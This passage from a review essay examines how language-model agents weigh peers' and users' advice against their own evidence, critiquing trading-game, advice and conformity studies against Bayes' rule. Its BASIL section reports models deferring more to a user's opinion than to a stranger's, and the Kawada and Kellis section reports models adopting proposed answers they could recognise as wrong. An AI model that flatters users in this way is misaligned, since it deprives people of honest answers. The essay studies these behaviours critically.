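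This mistake can produce three of the behaviours in the table. An agent that ignores the other traders always values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. While the price is between 30 and 70, it follows its signal. At 70, it stays out after a good signal because it sees no profit in buying, but it still sells after a bad one. Above 70, it sells after either signal. Hansen and Lee describe a round in which every copy of Claude 3.5 stayed out after a bad signal at a price of 30, because it valued the asset at 30.

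How often a model appears rational therefore depends on how far the price happens to move. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions instead of four, the models followed their signal in only 45.1% of decisions with a responsive price and made the same trade on either signal in 20.3%. The professionals' figures were almost the same, at 45.7% and 19.0%. The professionals played only four sessions, with different signals, so neither comparison is exact. But the larger experiment offers little support for the claim that models trade more rationally than people when the price is responsive. The models still didn't herd, since all the trades that disregarded the signal went against the majority.

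The standard itself also has a problem. Following the signal is always best only if the price reflects what earlier traders knew, but the price rule treats a decision to stay out as uninformative. Suppose the price is 30 and agents buy on a good signal and stay out on a bad one, as Claude 3.5 did. Staying out then reveals a bad signal, but the price remains at 30. After two consecutive agents have stayed out, an agent with a good signal should value the asset at 15.5 and sell. This problem led Weizsäcker to count actual outcomes instead of relying on theoretical odds. Hansen and Lee judge their models by theoretical odds, though they recorded everything needed to measure what each choice revealed.

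### When herding would have paid

Theory and practice agree better when the price is sluggish, because the models nearly always followed their signals, which made their trades as informative as the theory assumes. Herding was the best choice in 36.6% of decisions, but the models never herded. So in more than a third of the 97.4% of decisions that Hansen and Lee call rational, the models should have herded.

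In one session, purchases led sales by three and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 again valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to buy in the first case and sell in the second. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought after either signal, and its plan to sell after a bad one was under-following.

People were not much better. Herding was the best choice in 39.5% of their decisions, but Hansen and Lee estimate that they herded in only 4.1% of all decisions, or about one opportunity in ten. Even if the models were wrong every time they departed from their signals, they made the best choice in 60.8% of decisions overall, while people did so in at most 55%. The models still did better, but by much less than the figures of 97% and 51% suggest.

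The fixed-price version allows a rough comparison with the urn experiments. The models followed their own signal in 99.7% of decisions, although herding was best in 38%. When purchases lead by two, an agent with a bad signal has a 70% chance of being right if it buys anyway. That is above both estimates of the crossing point from the pooled human experiments (0.61 and 0.68), so people would usually have bought. The models never did, so they have no crossing point.

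It isn't clear why the models ignored the history. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 read all the agents' stated reasons. It judged that, when the price was sluggish, the agents worked out the asset's value from the signal alone in 63% of these passages and considered the market trend or earlier trades in only 9.5%. However, a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision, and Claude 3.7 was one of the models being judged. Failure to consider the history also doesn't explain Llama 3's choices well. Llama 3 mentioned trends or earlier trades in 31% of its passages with a sluggish price and 67% with a fixed one, but still followed its signal every time.

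The prompt may have contributed. It asked for each action before one or two sentences of explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to commit to a trade before working anything out. But Claude 3.7 had such a stage, and it never herded either. Each agent also saw its own earlier reasons in every round, and one that began by writing that a bad signal means a value of 30 may have repeated itself. Rerunning the game without this record, and with the explanation before the action, would be an easy way to check.

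Other changes made little difference to herding. Hansen and Lee made the currency worthless, then worth a million pounds per lira. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They also gave the agents personalities, including a typical human partly driven by greed and fear. With these changes, the models herded in at most 0.5% of decisions in every version of the game.

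### Telling the models to herd

Hansen and Lee also ran sessions in which the prompt told the agents when herding was the best choice in theory. When the price adjusted slowly, herding was the best choice in 81.5% of decisions, and the agents herded in 47.4%. They conclude that the models remained averse to herding even when advised to do it.

The results for individual models suggest instead that three of them followed the advice almost without exception and a fourth consistently followed half of it. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 made the same trade on either signal in 87.5% of their decisions, exactly the share in which the advice applied. Claude 3.7 did so in 62.9% of its decisions, and the advice applied in 63.6%. Nova Pro never made the same trade on both signals. Whenever the advice applied, it traded on one signal and stayed out on the other. The pattern was similar in the fixed-price version,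 where the same three models herded at every opportunity and Nova Pro at about a quarter of them.

The average of 47.4% is lower partly because Hansen and Lee count a trade as optimal herding only if it goes with the majority. Some of the trades that Claude and Llama made regardless of their signal came when neither side was ahead, or went against the majority, which is odd if the models were following correct advice. Under the published price rule, herding can't be the best choice until one side leads by two, which can't happen before the third round. Advice to herd should therefore apply in at most six of the eight rounds, or 75%, but for three of the models it applied in seven. The prompts seem to have recommended herding more often than the theory justifies.

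Agents who received this advice had an average expected payoff of 15 lire, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. That gain is probably too high as well, because Hansen and Lee calculate expected payoffs from a formula that treats every earlier purchase as evidence of a good signal. This assumption is reasonable while agents follow their signals, but not after they start to herd.

Suppose that the first two agents buy because of their signals and the next three merely copy them. The price is now 69. For a sixth agent with a bad signal, the asset is worth 68.6, because only the first two purchases carry information, so buying would lose a little money. The formula instead gives a value of 96 and a profit of 27 lire from buying, because it counts the copies as independent evidence, an error that a rational herder has to avoid.

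### Reversing the colours

In another variation, Hansen and Lee replaced the white and blue signals with green and red ones. When green was the good signal and red the bad one, the results hardly changed. When they reversed the colours and told the models so, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% to 50.8% with a sluggish price.

Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro still followed their signals every time. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of its signal in all 256 decisions, as if it had read green as good regardless of the instructions. Llama 3 followed its signal in 3% of its decisions and made the same trade on either signal in half of its decisions.

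Hansen and Lee classify 29% of Llama 3's decisions as optimal herding, but a further 14% were trades that it made on either signal when neither side was ahead. In the first round of one session, before anyone had traded and there was a majority to copy, an agent bought on green, the bad signal, on the grounds that the asset was a good deal at 50. A model inclined to buy on either signal will appear to herd whenever purchases are in the lead. The first round gives a small independent baseline, and any test of herding should subtract the models' behaviour in that round from their later behaviour.

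With a responsive price, Nova Pro was also affected, and followed its signal either way in less than 1% of decisions. Even the original white and blue may not be neutral for every model. When Hansen and Lee asked the models what the colours meant in finance, Llama 3 described blue, the bad signal in the main experiment, as a sign of a rising market. It still followed nearly all its signals in that experiment.

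### What is good for the trader and bad for the market

Hansen and Lee are mainly interested in financial stability, for which under-following could be useful. They simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds each, with a price that adjusted slowly. When all traders followed their own signals, the price converged on the asset's true value. When all traders maximized their expected profit, and so herded when that was profitable, the price usually converged faster. But in some of these markets the first few signals were wrong, everyone copied them, and the price settled at the wrong extreme, so the average error never fell to zero.

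This is an example of Banerjee's herd externality. An agent that ignores its peers earns less but keeps supplying information to those who come later. However, the simulation gives every trader an independent signal, so it doesn't show that markets would be safe with such agents. Hansen and Lee point out that if institutions also use AI to interpret the news, the signals may become alike, and prices could then move together without traders copying each other.

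### Advice with stated accuracy

The trading agents had to work out that another agent's purchase implied a good signal. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the model did not have to make this inference. Its prompt gave the accuracy of the private clue and of each adviser, along with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

Each of the nine models decided 52 medical, 52 legal and 52 investment cases three times. In the medical task, for example, vomiting pointed to appendicitis and abdominal pain to sigmoid diverticulitis. The prompt labelled each adviser as human or AI, and the model gave a decision and a confidence between 50 and 100.

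In the legal and investment tasks, all nine models chose the favoured answer in every case where it led by two or more pieces of evidence. These cases should include those in which three advisers all contradicted the private clue, which would mean that every model went against its own evidence when outnumbered three to one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took part in the trading game, where it never went against its own evidence, although it often should have. The difference may therefore lie more in the task than in the model. Models appear to use their peers' answers when told how reliable those peers are, but not to use their peers' actions when they have to infer what those actions reveal. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

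*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. Bayes' rule can be written as a sum of the log-odds from each piece of evidence, and the study fitted a multiplier to each term. A multiplier of 1 means that a model weighted the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The table also shows the accuracy each multiplier implies.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on private clue | Weight on advisers | Implied accuracy of clue | Implied accuracy of an adviser |
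|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave too little weight to all the information they had. In the legal task, where all the evidence was weak, they gave too much weight to advisers and slightly too little to their own clue. The study interprets this as a change of motive, in which models use others' opinions as evidence when information is reasonably good, but respond to something like the social pressure that Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence when it is poor.

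This interpretation is open to doubt because each task had its own accuracy, so the legal task differed from the others in subject and wording as well as in uncertainty. A model might defer to colleagues about a trial for reasons unrelated to the 55% figure. An experimenter would have to vary the accuracy within one task to isolate the effect of uncertainty.

The weights also make a small discrepancy look large. They seem to come from the models' stated confidence, since the logarithm used in the calculation isn't defined for a choice that a model makes every time. In the legal task, the correct probabilities for the favoured answer were 55%, 60% and 65%, and the models' average confidence was 56.7%, 61.4% and 68.2%, a difference of about three percentage points at most. Log-odds are close to zero near 50%, so a difference of this size can change a multiplier greatly.

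A simpler explanation is that the models do not adjust enough to the stated accuracy of advisers. The last column of the table supports this, since the models acted as if advisers were right 58% to 65% of the time, while the true figures range from 55% to 70%. An agent that assumes most advisers are moderately reliable will trust weak ones too much and strong ones too little, even if it has no tendency to please them. This would still be over-following in the legal task, but it would call for a different remedy, such as showing the model its advisers' record.

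The models gave advisers labeled as human and advisers labeled as AI practically the same weight in all three tasks. This is also some evidence that they weren't seeking approval, since a model trained to satisfy people might defer more to humans, although it could also have learned to agree with anybody.

The models may also follow advisers too readily, since they leaned towards them in the legal cases where the evidence was even. This would be an error only if they still preferred the advisers when the clue was slightly stronger. The study didn't test this, because the clue and the advisers were equally accurate in every task.

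The study also says that this way of weighting evidence appears to be universal across the nine models, because its statistical analysis found no variation between them. However, the analysis allowed the models to differ only in their general preference for one of the two answers. It assumed that all nine shared the same weights, so it couldn't have detected a model that trusted advisers more than the others did. In the cases with even evidence, the models did differ widely.

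### Systems that herd by design

Researchers can also build agents that follow Bayes' rule, and these agents herd for the reasons given in 1992. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) proposed an agent with two parts. A language model reads a text, such as a product review, and reduces it to a few simple measurements. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these measurements with earlier agents' choices, and picks an action.

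Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of such agents will form an information cascade after a finite number of steps, even if each agent passes on a limited number of its private observations. To delay the cascade, they let a controller decide how long agents should reveal their observations, which reduces privacy, before they are allowed to herd. Under certain assumptions, the best policy is to let agents herd when the shared belief crosses a threshold.

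These theorems apply to the program that uses Bayes' rule, not to a language model that makes the decision itself. Hansen and Lee's agents did almost the reverse of what the theorems predict. A designer could have added such a program to the trading game, and it could have calculated the right value of the asset from the trade history in a few lines of code.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also describe a test that does apply to ordinary language models. The test checks whether some set of goals, together with some cost of paying attention, could explain an agent's choices. To pass, the agent must have taken actions that served those goals at least as well as any other action would have, given the circumstances in which it took them. It must also have been unable to do better overall by swapping the attention it paid in one setting for the attention it paid in another. In a small example, they applied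 the test to 200 decisions by an agent that rated the severity of hate speech.

An agent can pass this test and still misjudge its peers. The analyst can choose whichever goals and attention costs best fit the agent's behavior, so an agent that never looks at a trade history could pass if the analyst assumes that reading it takes too much effort. The rational expectations test is stricter because the experimenter sets the payoff in advance.

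### Markets without private signals

Researchers also use the word "rational" in other experiments with model traders, but most of these experiments don't measure whether agents copy each other rationally. In their review, Hansen and Lee describe a study by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which agents decided how much cash to invest in a risky asset. The agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate what the asset was worth, and they tended to price it near that value. Since no agent knew anything that the others didn't, they could not have gained information by copying each other.

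Muntoni (2025) had models forecast prices from past ones. The resulting prices were steadier and closer to the asset's real value than those of human traders, but the result depended on the models' temperature setting and the wording of the prompt. In similar experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) concluded that models do not form strictly rational expectations, though their answers varied less than people's.

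In forecasting experiments of this kind, an agent has rational expectations if its forecasts are not wrong in any predictable way. An agent that always expects prices to keep rising after a rise does not meet this standard if prices often fall back. Weizsäcker's test concerns expectations about how much can be learned from other people's choices. A trader could meet either standard without the other, for example by forecasting prices without bias but never learning anything from a peer's decision.

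## How far models move on advice, compared with Bayes' rule

In the trading game and the advice tasks, the experimenters wrote each agent's private evidence into its prompt. More often, an agent's own evidence is what it already knows or can work out, and nobody tells it how accurate that is. Three studies therefore measure how strongly a model favours an answer before it sees any advice. They then calculate how far the advice should move the model and compare that with how far it does. Two of them find that models give up their own answers too readily, the reverse of what happened in the trading game.

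### An adviser of stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models the name of a city and two possible latitudes. Gemma 3 12B, the Google model they examined most closely, chose correctly about three times in four. In a second prompt, they gave the models another language model's answer and that model's stated accuracy (50% to 100%), and asked for a final choice.

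The adviser was fictional, and the experimenters made it agree with the model's first answer, contradict it, or give no answer. They also showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these settings.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by recording the probability that the model gave to each option as it answered, then rescaling these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. This adds nothing to the prompt, so when the first answer is hidden, the model has no record of its first attempt, but the experimenter still knows how confident it was.

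An ideal observer applies Bayes' rule to the model's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose the model is 80% sure of B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The odds for B fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so confidence in B should drop by 17 points, to 63%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, its confidence in B would drop by 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch to A. After supporting advice, it moved 1.095 times as far as it should have. If the adviser had said B, that would take its confidence to 91% instead of 90%. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same imbalance, with ratios of 3.40 and 2.44 for opposing advice and 1.26 and 1.08 for supporting advice.

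Such ratios can mislead when the correct change is tiny, because even a small error then produces a large ratio. But the absolute differences are also large. After opposing advice, the three models' confidence in their first answers ended 0.30 to 0.34 below the ideal on average.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the confidence level at which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer half the time when advisers were modestly accurate. A rational agent should change its answer when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the probability that advice contradicting the first answer was right at the confidence level where the model changed its answer half the time.

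| Adviser's stated accuracy | Rational switching point | Model's switching point | Payoff of contradicting at the model's switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The last column gives crossing points, as defined in the rational expectations test. They are far below 0.5, while people in cascade games had crossing points of 0.61 to 0.68. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.09 on the separate questions. Even if the model were right nine percentage points less often than its confidence implied, the crossing points would still be only 0.32, 0.24 and 0.26.

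The model's behavior in the first row is the hardest to defend. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this fact. Yet the model usually switched unless it was more than 77% sure. The reported averages imply that when the adviser gave no answer, the model changed its own only about 12% of the time, even though the prompt still offered it the chance to change, which might have hinted that its answer was wrong.

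### The pull of an answer the model can see

Gemma 3 12B was less likely to change its mind when it could see its first answer. After opposing advice, it switched in 39.2% of trials with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never abandoned an answer it could see, and its confidence in that answer ended 0.21 above the Bayesian ideal, compared with a gap of 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Seeing its own answer gives the model no new information about a city's latitude, so the extra confidence is unjustified.

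Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even. It changed a planted wrong first answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. In a version with invented cities, where the prompt listed all the latitudes, showing an answer still reduced changes of mind from 33.2% to 17.2%, so the effect wasn't just text in the prompt overriding what the model remembered from training.

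The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect depends on the answer being the model's own. An answer from a similar model should carry some weight, but here it had no measurable influence, while an adviser whose stated accuracy was no better than a coin toss had a large one.

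The two errors can cancel out. When Gemma 3 27B received opposing advice and could see its first answer, its final confidence was within 0.01 of the ideal on average, even though it gave too much weight to both the advice and that answer. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the confidence boost that Gemma 3 12B got from seeing its answer, and found that the model still moved 2.0 times as far as it should have.

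The order in which agents answer and read may therefore matter a good deal. In a debate, each agent typically answers first and can still see its answer when it reads its peers' replies. In a sequence, an agent reads its predecessors' answers before giving its own, which is closer to the condition where the model's first answer was hidden. Asking agents to answer first might reduce over-following, but not in every model. When o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, could see its first answer, the rate at which it changed its mind after opposing advice fell from 81.8% to 36.2%. In GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

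### Evidence or deference

A model that moves towards a user's opinion may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the opinion as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They asked six models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. Each question came in three forms. One contained no opinion, one added that a person with a common first name believed in a certain outcome, and one replaced the name with "I".

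Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between two of these forms. The stranger and the user express the same opinion, so any extra movement towards the user should reflect deference rather than information. The table gives the average changes as factors by which the odds grew, so 1 means no change.

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
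|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The extra effect is positive in all six models, but its size depends on how the experimenter asks. When Atwell and colleagues questioned each model five times instead of once, the figure for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 3.20 to 1.42. The extra effect may also be rational. A user may know more about their own conversation than a stranger does, and a model that allows for this would look deferential.

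The stranger is the better comparison for agents that read one another's answers. The largest effect in that column, 1.38, is the effect a source would have on a rational agent if it were right 58% of the time on a two-answer question. This is a modest response, but nobody can tell whether it is the right one because the prompt gives no information about the stranger's accuracy. The stranger also appears to be human, though labelling an adviser as human or AI made practically no difference in the earlier advice tasks.

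BASIL's normative measure checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The experimenter asks the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last answer from the other three. For example, if a model gives the outcome a 50% chance, and gives the evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome occurs and a 30% chance if it does not, it should give the outcome a 67% chance given the evidence. The measure doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

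However, the evidence in the Bayesian calculation is a new fact about the situation, so the target stays the same when a stranger or user states a belief. An agent that rightly treats a well-informed opinion as evidence can therefore be marked down. By this standard, the third agent in the 1992 cascade example would be making an error by following two predecessors, although doing so is sensible. The target may be acceptable for opinions that carry no information, but it is the wrong test for informative peers.

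The user's opinion also changed the models' error little compared with its existing size. Without any opinion, the models' probabilities typically missed the Bayesian target by 0.20 to 0.45, and adding the user's opinion changed this error by between −0.03 and +0.06. Atwell and colleagues report that deference increased the error when a model had already moved too far and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The first finding is true by construction, because a model that is already above the target and moves further up must end further away. The second is a useful warning that a model can come closer to the rational answer merely by deferring to the user.

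### Training for consistent updates

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the six models, to update more consistently. Their first method, BayesSFT, trained the model to reproduce the 600 of its own answers that were closest to the Bayesian target, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Their second, BayesDPO, used pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one closer to the target. Both methods significantly reduced the model's Bayesian error.

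The effects on deference were mixed. BayesSFT reduced the extra effect of a user's opinion from 3.20 to 1.13, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from 0.96 to 1.93. The model treated users and strangers more alike partly because it followed strangers more. With BayesDPO, the effects were 1.50 for users and 1.34 for strangers. Under repeated questioning, BayesSFT increased the total shift towards the user's opinion, while BayesDPO reduced it.

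A model that learned this lesson perfectly would give the same probability whatever anyone else believed. That would reduce flattery, but an agent with reliable peers would then follow them too little. A version for groups of agents would need targets that account for the peers' accuracy. For example, when a peer who is right 70% of the time picks one of two answers, the target could multiply the odds of that answer by 7/3.

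### The prior weight

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of a message with one formula:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp φ(y)

- y is any possible answer.
- q(y) is the probability that the model gives to that answer before the message arrives, and p(y) is the probability afterwards.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.
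- 1+a is the prior weight, the share of the model's initial preferences (measured in log-odds) that survives when the message arrives.
- φ(y) is the tilt, the amount that the message itself adds to an answer. It is zero for every answer except the one the message proposes, and exp turns it from log-odds into a factor.

With only two answers in play, the formula reduces to a small change in Bayes' rule. The odds for the model's own answer after opposing advice are

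(odds before)^(prior weight) ÷ strength of the advice

Bayes' rule has a prior weight of 1. Suppose the odds are 9:1 in favour of an agent's own answer, and a peer who is right four times in five contradicts it. The peer's advice divides those odds by 4, so a rational agent ends at 2.25:1 and keeps its answer. With a prior weight of 0.4, the 9:1 counts as 9^0.4, or 2.4:1. Dividing by 4 leaves 0.6:1, so the agent switches, although its own answer is right 69% of the time in this situation.

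| Prior weight | Final odds for own answer, starting from 9:1 | Initial odds needed to resist the advice | Crossing point for this advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25:1 | 4:1 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.04:1 | 8.4:1 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.60:1 | 32:1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.39:1 | 1,024:1 | 0.004 |

A low prior weight does little harm to an agent that starts out unsure, because odds of 1:1 stay at 1:1 whatever the weight. It harms agents that have good evidence of their own. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments, people with good evidence were also the ones who herded too much.

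Kawada and Kellis estimated prior weights in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. They first measured the probabilities each model assigned to the right answer and various wrong ones. Then a user or a software tool, such as a calculator, proposed one of these values, and they measured the probabilities again. The prior weight is the slope of the final log-odds plotted against the initial log-odds. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 further combinations of model and subject.

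Measurement error may account for some of this shortfall. The initial probabilities are only a rough measure of how much the model favours an answer, and Kawada and Kellis put the reliability of this measure at 0.38 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a slope, as it did with Weizsäcker's curve for people, so a model with a true prior weight of 1 could appear to have a lower one. Researchers could test how much of the shortfall comes from noise by sending the model messages of the same form that propose no answer.

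A low prior weight is not over-following by itself either, because the outcome also depends on the tilt, and the messages in this experiment gave no information about how reliable their sources were. The measured tilts were at least 7 on the log-odds scale, and a tilt of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. That would be absurd for a question with two options but can be reasonable in arithmetic. If a source is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers, it rarely names any particular wrong number, so the odds of the number it names rise by a factor of 1,000. If a source keeps making the same mistake, its answer is much weaker evidence when it names that number.

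The formula offers a simpler explanation for the imbalance that Kumaran and colleagues found and attributed to a special sensitivity to contradiction. In the earlier example, the model is 80% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the model gives its prior a weight of 0.65 and treats the adviser as right 81% of the time, its confidence ends at 37% after opposing advice and 91% after supporting advice, exactly as the measured ratios imply. Discounting its own view and overrating the adviser both lower the model's confidence when the adviser disagrees, but nearly cancel out when the adviser agrees.

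This example is not fitted to their data. A low prior weight alone would not explain the results, because it moves the odds toward even but cannot reverse them, and Gemma switched its answer when an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss disagreed with it. The discount would also have to apply only when the adviser names an answer, since the model's confidence hardly changed when the adviser gave none.

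The formula discounts the model's current belief each time a new message arrives. With a prior weight of 0.4, the agent's initial view would have a weight of 0.16 after two messages and about 0.01 after five. In tests with two messages, the effect of the second depended on what the model believed after the first, and hardly at all on its original view. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones. An agent that reads its peers' answers one at a time may therefore end up giving little weight to its own evidence, though messages that merely repeated one another followed a different pattern.

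### The reliability a source needs

The same source can help one model and harm another. Kawada and Kellis calculate how reliable a source must be before consulting it improves a model's accuracy:

required reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong suggestion) ÷ (accuracy after a right suggestion − accuracy after a wrong suggestion)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model gets 30% of questions right alone, 95% after a right suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. A right suggestion raises its accuracy far more than a wrong one lowers it, so suggestions help on average if the source is right more than about 13% of the time. A strong model gets 90% right alone, 98% after a right suggestion and 40% after a wrong one, so the source must be right more than about 86% of the time to help. A source that is right 70% of the time would therefore raise the weak model's accuracy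 from 30% to 72.5% and lower the strong model's from 90% to about 81%.

Consulting a source could not make a rational agent less accurate if the agent knew how reliable the source was, because it could always keep its own answer. But on sums that the models almost always got right alone, a wrong suggestion close to the correct answer reduced accuracy from 100% to 41%. On sums that they almost never solved, a similar wrong suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because suggesting a number also makes nearby numbers more likely answers, including the correct one.

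"Weak" and "strong" here describe a model's ability on a particular question, so how reliable a source must be to help varies within a single model. In all nine models, the required reliability ranged from below zero on hard questions, where any source would help, however unreliable, to at least 0.68 on easier ones. (The paper's text puts the upper figure at 0.95 or more for every model, but its table gives 0.68 for Qwen3-14B.) A source that is right 60% of the time would help each model on some questions and harm it on others. Any rule based only on the source, such as always trusting a certain tool or always ignoring a certain peer, will therefore be wrong for one of these groups of questions.

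How much this matters depends on the source. If the source is right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when that helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. These figures assume that the questions are evenly spread from hard to easy and that a model reacts the same way however reliable the source is. But the models in Kumaran's study followed more accurate advisers more often, so telling a model how reliable its source is might prevent some of the harm.

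The kind of mistake a source makes matters, as well as the number. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a question and had a source propose it. Gemma 4 31B accepted this answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers of similar size. A peer from the same developer is especially likely to propose that answer, because models from one company tend to share errors, as the first section described. A rational agent would be cautious, because when many models make the same mistake, one more model making it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

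### Adopting answers that fail a check

An agent could avoid adopting a peer's wrong answer by checking it first. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models do this, using logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solution must satisfy all of them. When a user or tool proposed a solution that broke at least one condition, each of the twelve models tested returned it as its own answer in 93% to 100% of trials.

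The same models could often tell that these solutions were wrong. When they were asked only to check the solutions and could write out their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution, then used every one of them when asked to solve the puzzle.

This check included only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. But when Kawada and Kellis asked about individual conditions, some satisfied and some broken, eleven of the twelve models were clearly better than chance. A more serious problem is that ten of the twelve did no better than chance when they had to judge a whole solution in one word, without working through it first. A model that answers quickly may therefore use a bad solution because it never checks it, rather than because it ignores the result of a check.

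Results on physics and biology problems partly support this explanation. The models could use up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working before they answered, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. They adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check. Gemma 4 31B, which sometimes worked for longer, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was short and 21% of the time when it was long. This is only suggestive, because longer working may have coincided with easier questions. In the task with the easiest check, which was to compare two strands of DNA letter by letter, models were also less likely to use an answer if they had rejected it.

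In at least one model, however, information about an error seems to be present but have no effect. Kawada and Kellis could tell from the models' internal activity whether a proposed number had the right last digit, more reliably in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 4 E4B (0.84 against 0.75, with chance near 0.47). Strengthening this signal changed Gemma's answers but not Llama's.

Copying an answer after it fails a check is a different fault from misjudging a peer's accuracy, so telling the agent how often its peer is right would not fix it. A designer could instead run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software discard any answer that fails. In the puzzles, using a bad solution often did little immediate harm, because the model had little chance of finding a good one. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone. But a later agent that sees the copied answer cannot know that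 its predecessor would have rejected it.

### From tools to peers

Kawada and Kellis discuss groups of agents, but they tested only messages from users and tools. The prior weight was 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and it was lower for tools in all nine models. Measurement noise can't easily explain this gap, because both estimates use the same initial probabilities. These results don't establish the prior weight when a peer proposes the answer, because models might treat a peer like a user, like a tool or like neither.

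Developers may, without realising it, partly decide how far an agent moves on a peer's advice, because software that connects agents has to put the peer's message somewhere in the prompt. Kumaran's experiment put the adviser's answer in the user's message. Another system might return it as the output of a tool, and if the model weighs advice by where it appears in the prompt, the same answer would then change the agent's view more.

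Wording could have a similar effect. Users who wrote that their calculator had shown a number persuaded the models more often than users who said they believed the number was the answer, with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. The models could not check whether anyone had used a calculator. A peer that mentions a calculation might persuade them in the same way, even if it never did one.

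Of the three studies, Kumaran's comes closest to testing advice from a real peer, because the prompt described the adviser as another language model. There too, the models moved further than Bayes' rule justifies. The strangers in BASIL moved models much less, but they gave only an opinion, with no stated accuracy. An experimenter could measure the prior weight for peers directly by repeating the arithmetic test with the same numbers, attributed to another agent of stated accuracy. The message would appear in the user's turn in some runs and in a tool's output in others. This method needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, which are easiest to get from openly released models. The twelve models that Kawada and Kellis tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the prior weights of the largest commercial models remain unknown.

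## Groups of peers who all give the same wrong answer

Most experiments on conformity in language models show a model several peers who all give the same wrong answer, and count how often the model gives that answer too. The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments* (1952) examined what leads people to resist or yield to a group that contradicts the facts.

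### Asch's experiment and its version for models

In Asch's experiment, a volunteer joined seven to nine other people who were secretly working for him, and each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others answered first, and on some rounds they all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that volunteers repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of these rounds. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one of the others gave the right answer. The magazine *The Psychologist* reports that 76% of volunteers repeated the wrong answer at least once.

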